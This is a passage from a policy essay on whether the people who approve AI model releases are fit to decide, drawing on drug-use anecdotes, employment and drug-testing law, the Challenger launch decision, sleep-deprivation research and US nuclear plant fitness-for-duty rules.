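Evidence on drug use is less specific than the accounts of working hours. *Silicon Valley Has a Drug Problem*, a psychiatrist's opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, describes people in technology taking stimulants to work, sedatives to sleep and psychedelics for inspiration. The psychiatrist has trained in therapy assisted by ketamine and MDMA, and spends about half of their clinical time helping patients recover from difficult drug experiences. They would therefore see many such patients even if the problem were rare among engineers. The article gives no figures for how many people take these drugs, either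 across the industry or at AI labs.

Other anecdotes point the opposite way. One co-founder of an AI company, quoted by Axios, described the mood among founders in 2025 as "no drinking, no drugs", along with long hours, weightlifting and sleep tracking. This is one person's impression of a fashionable group, and it is no better evidence than the psychiatrist's.

A survey of drug use would need to question a representative sample of lab staff anonymously and separate people who approve models from everyone else. Each lab has so few approvers that an honest answer might identify the person who gave it. The survey would also measure use rather than impairment. A prescribed stimulant may help someone with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder judge a safety case, while a legal sleeping pill taken at three in the morning may worsen someone's judgment at eight.

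The psychiatrist claims that psychedelics can produce an extraordinary sense of certainty and, in vulnerable people, contribute to grandiose thinking. If that is right, an approver in that state would have no reason to report themselves, because they would feel unusually clear-headed. The psychiatrist also claims that people around a very powerful leader may be too frightened, or too dependent on the leader's money, to challenge that leader. If so, peer observation would be weaker for the people whose decisions matter most.

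Press reports about individual executives' habits can't replace a survey. Even an accurate report that somebody once took a drug would not show that they were impaired when they approved a particular model.

### What the law allows a lab to ask

American law lets AI labs schedule very long weeks. According to *AI skulle ge mer fritid*, a news report by the Swedish outlet Realtid, the United States has no general limit on hours for anyone over 16, whereas European Union rules cap the average week at 48 hours, including overtime. Britain kept a similar limit after leaving the EU, but workers can opt out of it. Both sets of rules also allow exceptions for managing executives who control their own time. At Google DeepMind in London, the limit may therefore protect an engineer who prepares the evidence for a model's release but not the executive who approves it.

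Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer may require a medical examination of staff at any level, or ask them a question likely to reveal a disability, only if this relates to the job and is necessary for the business. The employer usually needs objective signs that a medical condition is affecting someone's work or making them dangerous. Regular checks are easier to justify in jobs such as flying or policing, where sudden illness can endanger the public. It is unsettled whether approving an AI model belongs in that group. A lab could probably ask an approver when they last slept, because the answer need not reveal a disability, but it would find it harder to justify asking which medicines they take.

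The Act doesn't protect an employee who is currently using illegal drugs, and it doesn't count a test for them as a medical examination. It does protect people who no longer use drugs and have recovered from addiction or are still in treatment.

State and city law can be stricter. California's constitution protects privacy against private companies as well as the government, and the state's courts have accepted drug tests for job applicants more readily than random tests for existing staff outside safety-critical jobs. Since 2024, most employers in the state may not penalise someone for using cannabis off duty, or for a test that finds only the inactive traces it leaves in the body. They may still forbid staff to be high at work. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, bans random testing by private employers. A company there can generally test an employee only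 if it has reasonable grounds to think the employee is impaired, and only in a job where impairment endangers somebody's physical safety. A lab that wanted to test the staff who approve releases would have to argue that a bad release endangers somebody's physical safety.

These laws would make it hard for a lab to copy the nuclear industry's drug tests, which screen for such traces of marijuana. The tests could also flag someone taking prescribed amphetamines, while missing ketamine and LSD, which are closer to the psychiatrist's concerns.

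The Drug-Free Workplace Act of 1988 covers companies with large enough federal contracts, but it exempts contracts for commercial products and services, so selling an agency ordinary access to a chatbot may not count. A covered lab must ban illegal drugs from the workplace and warn staff about their dangers. Employees who work on the contract must tell the company if they are convicted of a drug offence committed at work. The Act doesn't require testing, and it doesn't cover fatigue or drinking.

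Security Executive Agent Directive 3, in force since 2017, comes closest to a duty of peer observation. It applies to people with access to classified US government information or in sensitive government posts. They must report certain facts about themselves, including arrests and treatment for alcohol or drug problems. They must also report conduct such as alcohol abuse or illegal drug use by others the directive covers, and apparent mental health problems that could affect those people's ability to protect secrets.

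At a lab, this would cover employees who hold clearances for defence or intelligence work, and the chief executive only if they held one too. Reports go to the officials responsible for the clearance, who decide whether that person can still be trusted with secrets. Someone could lose their clearance and still have the authority to approve a public release. Lawmakers and officials did not write any of these rules with release decisions in mind.

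### Objections to a fitness standard

A lab could still adopt a standard of its own, within those limits. Its staff would have good reasons to object.

The most obvious problem with fitness checks is privacy. A manager who learns that an employee has insomnia, a drinking problem or a dying parent can't forget it when deciding on promotions. Anthropic has only one Responsible Scaling Officer, so if the company announced that the officer had failed a fitness check, colleagues would speculate about the cause. A standard could limit this by recording only whether someone was available to sign.

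People receiving treatment have a more serious objection. A crude standard could exclude an executive who takes antidepressants and functions well, while passing a colleague with untreated depression who has told nobody. That would be unfair and would make decisions worse. Any standard should therefore concern what a person can do that day, such as follow an argument through a long document and notice what is missing, rather than list forbidden diagnoses.

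Concealment may be the hardest problem to solve, because senior people have the most authority to lose by admitting they are unfit. A strict rule could even leave a lab with less information than before. For example, an executive who used to tell a friend on the committee that she had hardly slept might stop saying so once the friend had to report her. People who must report treatment for drinking or drug use may also put off getting treated.

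One objection to fitness checks is that a release can take weeks of testing, with written reports, advisers and several rounds of comments. One person's bad night should make little difference to such a process, because others can correct the mistake and the person can reread the report after the weekend. This is a convincing reason not to check most contributors. A lab that checked the fitness of every researcher who ran a test would annoy hundreds of people for very little gain.

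It works less well for the person who signs last. The weeks of preparation improve the evidence, but that person may still make the final judgement in one meeting at the end of the project's busiest week. At OpenAI, one person makes the decision, and nobody has to review it before it takes effect.

Other decisions are made much faster. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions late on a Sunday night in April 2025, and it now expects responders to assess a serious alert within 30 minutes. A tired responder cannot take a weekend to reconsider, and may be the only person awake who understands the problem.

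No public evidence links a bad release to an unfit approver, which is the strongest reason for caution. OpenAI's two failures had more obvious causes. The company discounted testers' unease, and nobody put separate warnings together. A lab with limited attention might do better to fix those problems first. But the evidence would probably look much the same if tiredness had contributed, because labs don't publish how long an approver had been awake, and approvers may not notice that sleep loss has impaired their judgement.

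That uncertainty makes it hard to justify an intrusive standard for everyone, but it is a reasonable basis for modest precautions covering the few people who give final approval or can restart something dangerous.

### Rest, a deputy and a way to step aside

The least intrusive precaution is to allow time for rest before the decision. A lab could require whoever gives the final approval to have had a full night off, and could hold the meeting in the morning. Nobody would need to disclose an illness or take a test. According to Fortune (2026), the Berkeley researchers similarly suggested that offices in general build pauses into work so that people can evaluate decisions and reconsider their assumptions.

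A night off before approval would be easy to arrange for a planned release, since the lab chooses the date. It would also cover people who don't realise they are tired, because they wouldn't have to report it. But one free night will not undo five weeks of short sleep, and an executive could spend it working at home. For the rule to work, the lab would also have to lighten the week before the approval by moving the deadline or starting the review earlier.

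Emergencies need a different rule, because if an agent is attacking another company at three in the morning, the person on call should stop it however tired they are. The lab could require rest only for decisions that increase the risk, such as restarting the run, and put no conditions on pausing. A responder who had been awake all night could shut down a test but would have to leave the restart to someone on the next shift. If the lab had too few people for another shift, the restart would have to wait.

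If Anthropic publicly named a deputy for each of its two signatories, the signatories could take time off more easily and wouldn't feel pressure to sign while ill. Each deputy must have the same power to refuse and must follow the evidence throughout, because someone new to a long safety case can't judge it properly in a few hours. The deputy should also work to a different deadline, because a deputy who had spent the month on the same launch would be exhausted too.

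Finally, an approver could have the right to step aside without giving a reason. The record would show only that the deputy had decided. Because the entry would be the same for a migraine, a hangover, a family crisis or a conflict of interest, it would reveal nothing about the approver's health. This suits private problems much better than a medical check does, and it doesn't require a lab to ask questions that disability law restricts.

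An approver could abuse the right to step aside by using it to avoid an unpopular decision, leaving a more junior person to take the blame. A lab could discourage this by checking whether someone steps aside mainly from difficult decisions, but frequent checks would start to undermine the promise not to ask. The right also doesn't help when someone is unfit but feels fine. A colleague would then have to suggest that they step aside, which is easier to say to an equal than to the chief executive.

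Whether staff use these arrangements depends largely on whether leaders do. If the chief executive hands a decision to a deputy one week and returns the next without fuss, others will believe they can do the same. Few will step aside if the chief executive is known and admired for approving the last model after two nights without sleep.

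## The Challenger launch: approval given by tired managers

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) found that the seals in a joint of the right-hand booster rocket had failed. It also reconstructed how managers had approved the launch, and its staff asked some of them how they had slept over the previous five days. AI labs don't publish how long the people who approve their releases have been awake.

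Those managers worked for NASA and had challenged a warning from a contractor's engineers. The investigators published nothing comparable about the contractor's executives, who overruled the engineers and recommended the launch, or about the senior NASA officials who gave final approval without hearing of the dispute.

### A signature at every level

NASA approved each flight through a flight readiness review, in which people at four levels certified in turn that the shuttle was ready. Contractors first certified in writing the parts they were responsible for. Morton Thiokol, which made the booster motors in Utah, gave its certificate to project managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. They endorsed it and passed it to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme from Texas. Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters, chaired the final review about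 two weeks before launch. A management team then stayed on call from 48 hours before launch and asked everyone to report new problems.

Joe Kilminster, a Thiokol vice-president, signed Challenger's booster certificate on 9 January. On 15 January he and Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, signed the endorsement. Neither document contained any mention of trouble with the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster joints, and the Commission found none in "several inches of paper" from the whole chain of reviews.

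Since December 1982, NASA had classed the seals as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after a shuttle returned with damage to a second, reserve seal, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger. Moore, Aldrich and the launch director, Gene Thomas, did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

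Aldrich told the Commission about another way he might have learned of the O-ring problem. Project managers had to log every anomaly from a flight and send it to his office before closing it. But Marshall's booster managers did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so they never logged it. A chain of signatures like this one adds little protection if each person relies on the certificate from the level below and the first certificate omits something.

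### Why the engineers feared the cold

Each booster was a stack of segments, with two O-rings sealing each joint. At ignition, gas pressure had to push the first ring into place before the metal parts of the joint moved apart. The second ring was a backup in case the first let gas through. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, feared that cold would make the rubber too stiff to move in time. He compared it to shoving a brick, instead of a sponge, into a crack. He was fairly confident that the seals would work during the first 170 milliseconds, but he did not think they had a high probability of working during the next 160 milliseconds. A ring slowed by cold might seal too late, when the second ring could no longer help.

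The coldest earlier launch, in January 1985, took place with the O-rings at 53°F (12°C). Hot gas got past the first ring and blackened the grease around almost a third of one joint. Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time on the morning of 28 January 1986. But gas had also passed a seal on a flight at 75°F (24°C), and Marshall's managers took this as evidence that temperature made no difference. Boisjoly replied that the leak had been much worse on the colder flight, but he could not quantify the danger when they asked him to.

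The flight data available that night included stronger evidence that cold affected the seals, but the participants compared only flights with damaged seals. When the Commission later included the undamaged flights, it found heat damage to seals on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300. Leaving out the undamaged flights was a mistake in the analysis, and Thiokol's engineers had prepared most of the charts during an ordinary working afternoon and evening in Utah.

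### The teleconference of 27 January

After the first call, which began at 5:45 p.m. Florida time, Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, thought Thiokol wanted a delay and advised telling Aldrich. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought the company was only raising questions and decided not to tell Aldrich.

A longer call with more people began at 8:45. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, presented the engineers' recommendation not to launch below 53°F. Mulloy then asked Kilminster, who said he could not recommend launching either. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's reasoning but would not recommend a launch over the contractor's objection. Thiokol could therefore have stopped the launch by standing by its recommendation.

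Mulloy disputed the evidence. NASA had no rule about joint temperature, and he objected to creating one on the eve of a launch after 24 successful flights. He argued that with a limit of 53°F, the shuttle might not fly until April. Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues, and they took about 30.

During the break, Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, tried again to explain the danger, using photographs and a sketch. They stopped when they saw they were not getting through. According to Boisjoly, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive in the room, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and one other manager then decided to recommend the launch. They reasoned that the first ring could survive three times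 the worst erosion yet seen, and that the second would hold if the first failed.

Lund later tried to explain in testimony why he had changed his mind. Normally Thiokol had to satisfy Marshall that its motor was ready. But that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and the engineers could not prove that the motor would fail. He said he should have noticed the reversal but did not. OpenAI's duty to pause after a serious alert avoids this reversal because whoever wants to continue still has the burden of proof.

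At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy wanted the recommendation in writing, so Kilminster signed it and faxed it to Florida and Alabama. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing after the call. He said that if anything went wrong, he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry. Others in the room told him it was not his concern.

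The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against the views of their engineers, to accommodate a major customer. But Mason testified that Marshall's remarks made little difference to him, and Hardy said that nobody was prevented from speaking. Some historians also think the Commission oversimplified events and gave too little weight to what Marshall's staff told it.

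### The officials who never heard the objection

At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz called Aldrich. They told him rough seas might keep ships from recovering the boosters, but they did not mention the argument over the seals. Mulloy testified that he considered the argument a matter for his own level that he and Thiokol had resolved.

At 5 a.m. they told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and then withdrawn it. Lucas was not in the launch approval chain, and he did not pass the matter on. He explained that he had seen a statement signed by Kilminster that the temperature would not be a significant problem. The signed statement helped hide the dispute because it recorded Thiokol's final position but not the engineers' objections. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI labs record who objected and why, which would address this problem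 directly.

The management team met again at 9 a.m. and discussed ice on the launch pad. Moore, Aldrich, Thomas and the director of Kennedy Space Center testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections before the launch. Thomas said he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known. Requiring these officials to get a good night's sleep would not have changed the decision, since they would still have approved the same misleading paperwork.

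### What investigators learned about the managers' sleep

NASA had already postponed the launch several times when it called off another attempt at 12:36 p.m. on 27 January because of high winds. Managers had lost sleep preparing for that attempt. The Commission reported in its human factors appendix that certain key managers had "obtained only minimal sleep" the night before the teleconference, or had been awake and on duty for extended periods because they had risen so early. The investigators thought that several days of irregular hours and too little sleep "may have contributed significantly to the atmosphere of the teleconference".

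The text of the appendix doesn't give each manager's hours of sleep or identify who was most tired. HuffPost, citing a 1988 report, gives a widely repeated figure of two hours' sleep before starting work at 1 a.m. If that shift began on 27 January, a manager on this schedule had been awake for almost 20 hours when the second call began and more than 22 when it ended. But the figure is secondhand and the managers are unnamed, so it can't show how tired Mulloy or Hardy was.

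There is even less evidence about how tired Thiokol's executives in Utah were. The investigators interviewed participants at Marshall and Kennedy, and their chart of sleep patterns covers Marshall's staff. The executives changed their recommendation between about 8:30 and 9 p.m. local time. They may have been tired after a difficult day, but nobody has shown that they had missed a night's sleep.

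The Commission avoided drawing a specific conclusion about whether work schedules had affected managers' judgment. It published the investigators' findings as an appendix, with the agreement of NASA officials, and left NASA to study the consequences. The investigators recommended that managers not combine launch duty and office work on the same day, and warned that cancelled launches increase time pressure, and with it the risk of lost sleep and errors of judgment. The cancellation on 27 January deprived managers of sleep and probably also made them less willing to accept another delay. A single event of this kind could also cause several reviewers at an AI lab to make errors at the same time.

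Later writers have often made the link sound firmer. *The effect of sleep restriction on cognitive performance in elite cognitive performers*, a systematic review, says that short sleep "may have led to poor judgement", which is a fair reading. *On-orbit sleep problems of astronauts and countermeasures* goes further and cites a report on the accident as naming lack of sleep and irregular schedules among the important reasons for the managers' error. The Commission did not find that. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Decisions Between 1-4 A.M* (1988), a panel of sleep scientists found no cause-and-effect relationship between drowsiness and disasters such as Challenger, but recommended limiting the hours of decision-makers as well as equipment operators. The newspaper also said the last decisions on Challenger were made before sunrise, which fits the 5 a.m. conversation with Lucas but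 not Thiokol's reversal.

### A case in which tiredness did contribute

Fatigue had played a clearer part in a near miss three weeks earlier. On 6 January 1986, during the countdown for another shuttle, console operators misread error messages and accidentally drained 18,000 pounds of liquid oxygen from the fuel tank. They were 11 hours into their third 12-hour night shift. Nobody discovered the loss until a temperature limit stopped the countdown 31 seconds before lift-off. The contractor's report, quoted in the investigators' appendix, listed fatigue as a major factor, alongside a poor display, inadequate training, poor communication and too few staff.

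The operators' case is easier to judge than the managers' because the operators pressed the wrong control, and investigators could see exactly what a more alert person should have done. An automatic limit also caught the error without anyone noticing it, whereas no comparable limit existed for the temperature of the booster joints.

The investigators found that ground crews worked very long hours. They examined the time cards of 429 Thiokol employees over 18 weeks and 2,451 employees of another contractor, Lockheed, over 14 weeks. Both companies required a director's approval for more than 20 hours of overtime in a week. Thiokol's employees exceeded that threshold 480 times and Lockheed's 2,512 times. One Lockheed team leader worked weeks of 60, 96.5, 94 and almost 81 hours in January. An electrician who supervised others worked 50 night shifts in a row. The Commission nevertheless concluded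 that work at the launch site had not contributed to the accident.

Averages had hidden much of this. Managers described typical overtime of 20 per cent as a six-day week, but that average included people who worked no overtime. About four in ten of Lockheed's staff worked all the weeks that exceeded the limit. If an AI lab reported only its average working week, that figure could also hide an exhausted approver.

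When investigators asked how the company kept people from becoming a safety hazard, Lockheed's deputy programme manager, David Owen, said that most overtime was voluntary and that supervisors kept watch. He added that "the people are not bashful; they get tired". He was relying on employees to say when they were tired and to watch each other, but his example of them watching each other was about fairness. They checked the overtime books because they did not want the next person to get all the extra work. Owen and a NASA director agreed that nobody monitored overtime for safety.

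A fixed limit seems to have worked better. Thiokol required a vice-president's approval to work more than 13 days in a row, and the number of unbroken runs of workdays dropped sharply beyond 12 days. Lockheed had no such general limit, and many more of its employees worked two weeks or more without a day off. The investigators thought Thiokol's policy might explain the difference, but they compared only selected employees with high overtime, and the two groups did different work. They described no equivalent limit on the hours of the managers who approved the launch.

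### Vaughan's explanation: damage that became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered an explanation that doesn't depend on fatigue. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to accept damaged seals, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. When engineers first saw unexpected damage, they studied it, concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety, and let the next shuttle fly. After that flight returned safely, they treated the damage as understood, and slightly worse damage later seemed like a small step. Nobody had to break a rule knowingly, because people followed the normal procedure for accepting a risk at each stage.

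AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a US patient safety website's summary of Diane Vaughan's book, also highlights her argument that knowledge was scattered among separate, often secretive parts of the organisation. This fits how Marshall handled the launch constraint. The managers who waived it thought they understood the risk, and the people above them did not know there was anything to ask about.

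Judging by the dates, Vaughan's account explains the years before the launch much better than fatigue does. Mulloy had waived the constraint for months, and Kilminster signed the first certificate 19 days before the accident. The Commission's appendix on how reviewers treated O-ring problems includes material from the readiness reviews of nine earlier missions, according to NASA's listing. Sleep loss could explain this pattern only if managers had repeatedly been exhausted when they made these decisions.

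Managers had also been overconfident about the shuttle as a whole. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman noted that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. By the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one. Fatigue from one night is unlikely to explain an official estimate a thousand times lower than the engineers'.

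In 2003 NASA lost another shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of foam damaged its wing. In its *Report Volume I* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board asked why NASA had continued to fly with known foam problems and why managers had dismissed engineers' concerns during the flight. Sally Ride, who served on both investigations, heard "echoes" of Challenger. Vaughan's theory predicts such repetition, because an organisation can keep its habits after its people change.

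Her theory explains less well why Thiokol refused and then agreed within two hours on 27 January, when the same executives had the same history and almost the same data throughout. The reversed burden of proof and a displeased customer explain the change reasonably well, and Lund's testimony supports the first. Tiredness could have made both harder to resist. It could also have made Marshall's managers more likely to repeat an old argument than to consider whether the cold had changed the problem. But Mulloy had accepted the risk before, so he might well have argued the same way had he been rested.

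### How sleep loss affects people in experiments

Experiments can show whether the hours that managers reportedly kept are long enough to impair performance. In *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment* (1997), Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid repeatedly gave 40 people a computer test of hand-eye coordination. The participants took it while staying awake for 28 hours, starting at 8 a.m., and in a separate session while drinking alcohol every half hour until their blood alcohol reached about 0.10 per cent. After 17 hours awake, they performed about as badly as they did with 0.05 per cent blood alcohol, the legal limit for drivers in many countries. After 24 hours, they performed as they did at about 0.10 per cent.

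A manager who had been up since 1 a.m. would have been awake for more than 17 hours when the second teleconference began. The comparison may overstate that manager's impairment, because Dawson and Reid's volunteers reached 17 hours awake after midnight, when the body clock also promotes sleep, while the manager would have reached it in the early evening. But the volunteers had started the day rested, and the manager would have had only two hours' sleep.

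Most people who work long weeks lose a little sleep each night rather than staying up for 24 hours. Bonnet and Arand (1995), in *We are Chronically Sleep Deprived*, reported that losing only 1.3 to 1.5 hours of sleep in one night could reduce alertness the next day by up to 32 per cent. The test they cite measures how quickly people fall asleep when given the chance, so it does not show that decisions get a third worse.

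In *The cumulative cost of additional wakefulness* (2003), Hans Van Dongen and colleagues studied the effects of repeated short nights on 48 healthy adults. Most spent 14 nights in a laboratory with four, six or eight hours in bed, while the others went three nights without sleep. Performance declined steadily in the four- and six-hour groups. By the end, the six-hour group had as many lapses of attention as people who had missed a whole night's sleep, and the four-hour group had about as many as people who had missed two.

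The volunteers did not notice how much worse they were getting. Their ratings of their own sleepiness rose at first and then almost levelled off, while their performance kept falling. The ratings also did not differ clearly between the four-hour and six-hour groups. This is the best experimental reason not to rely on self-report alone to guard against fatigue. Someone in the second week of short nights may honestly say they have adapted while their performance is still getting worse. Calvin French-Owen's schedule while he was building Codex at OpenAI was close to the six-hour group's and lasted much longer.

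Sleep loss impairs some abilities more than others. In *A meta-analysis of the impact of short-term sleep deprivation on cognitive variables* (2010), Julian Lim and David Dinges combined 147 tests from 70 articles on people who had gone without sleep for up to two days. Sleep loss increased lapses in simple attention by 0.78 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores normally vary), but it lowered accuracy in reasoning by only 0.13, which was too little to distinguish reliably from no effect.

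If scores follow a bell curve, the average sleep-deprived person has more attention lapses than about 78 per cent of rested people and reasons worse than about 55 per cent of them, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. *Neuropsychological considerations for long-duration deep spaceflight* draws a similar distinction for short-term sleep loss but warns that prolonged disturbance probably affects memory and planning too. It describes a 1997 collision at the Mir space station, before which the cosmonaut steering a supply ship had reported poor sleep and had only two days of rest in four months.

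### Changing a plan, taking a risk and taking advice

Lim and Dinges's evidence suggests that a tired executive could follow a logical argument nearly as well as a rested one. But the Challenger managers also had to notice that the situation had changed and abandon a plan. Yvonne Harrison and James Horne tested these abilities in *One night of sleep loss impairs innovative thinking and flexible decision making* (1999). Ten volunteers played a realistic business game both with normal sleep and during 36 hours awake, and had to revise a marketing plan as new information arrived. Missing a night's sleep did not affect their scores on a separate test of critical reasoning, but they played the game much worse in the last four of the 36 hours. They repeated choices that had stopped working and had trouble recognising that conditions had changed.

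That is closer to a launch decision than a reaction-time test is, and it suggests that someone could pass a quick reasoning check and still be unfit to give approval. But it involved only ten people, who had been awake longer than anyone has claimed the Challenger managers had been.

Sleep loss may also change how much risk people accept. Angelina Maric and colleagues, in *Insufficient sleep* (2017), had healthy young men choose between financial gambles after a week of about five hours' sleep a night. The men took more risks than after normal sleep and did not notice the change. A single night without sleep had no such effect. If executives respond similarly, five weeks of short nights before an AI release might do more harm than one very late meeting, and the executives would not notice that they were taking more risks. But unlike the volunteers, who gambled for themselves, an approver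 mostly takes risks with other people's safety.

In *Sleep deprivation and advice taking* (2016), Jan Häusser and colleagues compared people who had missed a night's sleep with people who had slept normally. Both groups made estimates and could revise them after hearing an adviser. The sleep-deprived people gave the advice more weight, especially when the adviser was only moderately competent. When the adviser was very good, their accuracy also improved more than that of rested people. A tired approver might therefore give in more easily to a confident colleague, whether that colleague was right, like Boisjoly, or wrong, like Mulloy. The experiment does not explain why Lund accepted Marshall's view over his own engineers', since nobody has published how he had slept.

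Tiredness can also affect the person applying pressure. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Working World Has a Sleep Crisis* describes research by Christopher Barnes and colleagues that linked leaders' poor sleep to abusive behaviour towards their staff the next day. If a tired manager reacts more harshly to bad news, employees may stop reporting it, which would weaken a safety review even if the employees had slept well. There is no evidence that sleep loss prompted Hardy's remark about being appalled, and he testified that such penetrating questions were normal in readiness reviews.

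### The gap between a volunteer and an executive

None of these experiments measured how well an experienced executive decides whether to approve a dangerous project. Most of the volunteers worked alone on short tasks with clear scores. An executive has years of knowledge, colleagues to consult and usually more time, and so could make safer decisions than a volunteer who has slept equally badly.

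Experience does not necessarily protect people from sleep loss. Researchers were unsure whether people in demanding jobs respond to it differently from everyone else, which is partly why *The effect of sleep restriction on cognitive performance in elite cognitive performers* was needed. Such people may have learned to cope with short nights, or may only feel that they cope. The Commission's investigators thought the excitement just before a launch might offset some of the fatigue, but only up to a point.

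The experiments also leave out the pressure to approve, which is the hardest part of refusing. Volunteers disappoint nobody by giving the cautious answer, whereas Lund had to tell his company's biggest customer that a launch should wait while his own superior asked him to think like a manager. Researchers could measure the effect of this pressure better in a simulation, by giving rested and tired managers the same flawed safety case and having a senior colleague press them to approve it. They would need to count how often each group rejected dangerous projects and safe ones, because otherwise a tired manager who rejected everything would seem to judge risk well.

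## US nuclear power stations: testing, hour limits and observation by colleagues

Since 2009, US nuclear plants have had fixed limits on the working hours of staff who operate, maintain and guard reactors. The limits are part of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) fitness-for-duty rule, Part 26 of its regulations. Managers who approve a reactor's restart must take the rule's drug and alcohol tests, but the hour limits mostly don't apply to them. Challenger's investigators described no limit on the hours of the managers who approved the shuttle's launch.

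### Who the rule covers

Anyone allowed to enter a reactor's protected area without an escort is subject to testing and observation, whatever their job, so a plant manager has to give urine samples just as a welder does. The rule also covers contractors, staff who must report in person to the plant's emergency centres, and the people who run the testing programme. An executive at company headquarters who visits only with an escort and has no emergency role could fall outside it.

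The hour limits cover a smaller group. They apply to people who operate or maintain equipment important to safety, or who direct that work on site. They also apply to certain radiation, chemistry and fire brigade staff on each shift, and to guards.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Protecting Against Fatigued Nuclear Plant Workers* explains why the hour limits cover so few workers. The NRC limited the hours of people with "hands on" tasks, because a tired operator's mistake can take effect at once, and left out those whose work others would review. For example, a tired engineer might miscalculate how much power an emergency generator has to supply, but a second engineer must check the figure and a third person must approve it.

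This reasoning depends on the person who gives the final approval being alert, but the rule limits that person's hours only if they also do one of the covered jobs.

### From a test to a return to work

Plants test people before granting them access, at random, after certain accidents, and as a follow-up to an earlier violation. They also test for cause, when someone shows signs of possible substance abuse or there is credible information about it.

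A plant must carry out enough random tests each year to equal half the number of people in the pool. Someone tested on Monday goes back into the pool and can be picked again on Tuesday, so in any year about 39 per cent of workers are picked at least once. Random testing is unlikely to catch an occasional offender. Suppose a man comes to work drunk on 12 of his 220 working days. A random test has a 5.5 per cent chance of falling on one of those days, and he can expect one test every two years, so his chance of being caught is less than 3 per cent a year. Most of the benefit would have to come from people who stay sober because they might be tested.

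A breath test is positive at a blood alcohol level of 0.04 per cent, half the usual American limit for drivers. The threshold falls to 0.03 per cent after an hour at work and to 0.02 per cent after two. The body removes roughly 0.015 percentage points an hour, so a worker at 0.02 per cent after two hours probably arrived at about 0.05 per cent.

Drug tests take longer because a certified laboratory screens the sample and confirms any positive result by a second method. A doctor called the medical review officer then asks the worker whether there is a legitimate explanation, such as a prescription. *Nuclear Plants Reported More Than 1,100 Drug or Alcohol Testing Violations* (Moltzen, 2026) describes a case at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee. A licensed reactor operator gave a random sample on 17 July 2025, during a training week, and performed licensed duties two days later. On 28 July the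 laboratory reported cocaine metabolites well above the cutoff. Observation by colleagues had not led to a test, and no supervisor had seen a reason for one, though the result doesn't show that he was impaired at the controls.

After a worker's first confirmed positive test, the plant must withdraw their access for at least 14 days. The absence may be much longer, because a substance abuse expert has to assess the worker, set any treatment and judge that they are fit to return. The worker must also pass new tests, including a drug test with someone watching the collection. At least 15 unannounced tests follow over the next three years. After a second positive test, the worker loses access for at least five years. The Watts Bar operator tested positive again two months later, while trying to regain access.

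Anyone who tries to subvert a test, for example by handing over synthetic urine, loses access permanently. Someone who fails for the first time can still regain access, so a person who expects to fail has a good reason to take the test honestly.

Someone who wants help before failing a test can go to the plant's employee assistance programme, a counselling service. The counsellors must keep the person's identity confidential unless they believe the person's condition poses a hazard to that person or others. This exception is necessary, but it may give people with hazardous conditions the most reason to avoid the service.

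### A roster at the limit

eCFR's *Work hours* limits a covered person to 16 hours of work in any 24 hours, 26 in any 48, and 72 in any seven days. They must normally have ten hours off between shifts and a break of at least 34 hours in any nine days. Plants must also either give people a minimum number of days off or hold their average to 54 hours a week over a period of up to six weeks.

For example, an operator who works from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., Monday to Saturday, works exactly 72 hours, with 12 hours off each night and 36 hours off from Saturday evening to Monday morning, so the week is legal. On Wednesday the operator's replacement is late. The daily limit would allow four more hours, but the operator also worked 12 hours on Tuesday, so the 48-hour limit allows only two. Leaving at 9 p.m. gives the operator exactly ten hours off before Thursday's shift. The week would now total 74 hours,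 so the plant has to send the operator home two hours early on Saturday.

An operator can't keep working 72-hour weeks. An average of 54 hours a week allows 324 hours over six weeks, or 27 twelve-hour shifts. The days-off rule also limits operators to 27 shifts, because those on 12-hour shifts must have 2.5 days off a week, or 15 in six weeks. After three 72-hour weeks, an operator could work only 36 hours a week for the other three.

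A longer averaging period allows more long weeks in a row. Federal Register (2011) reports that the plants' trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, had asked the NRC to average the 54 hours over a calendar quarter. By the same arithmetic, a worker could then have worked six 72-hour weeks in a row before having to work shorter ones.

Calvin French-Owen's schedule at OpenAI would have broken several of these limits. If he was in the office at 7 a.m. and worked until 11 p.m., he would have just reached the daily maximum, which counts meals. A second such day would have brought him to 32 hours in 48, six over the limit, with only eight hours off between the two days.

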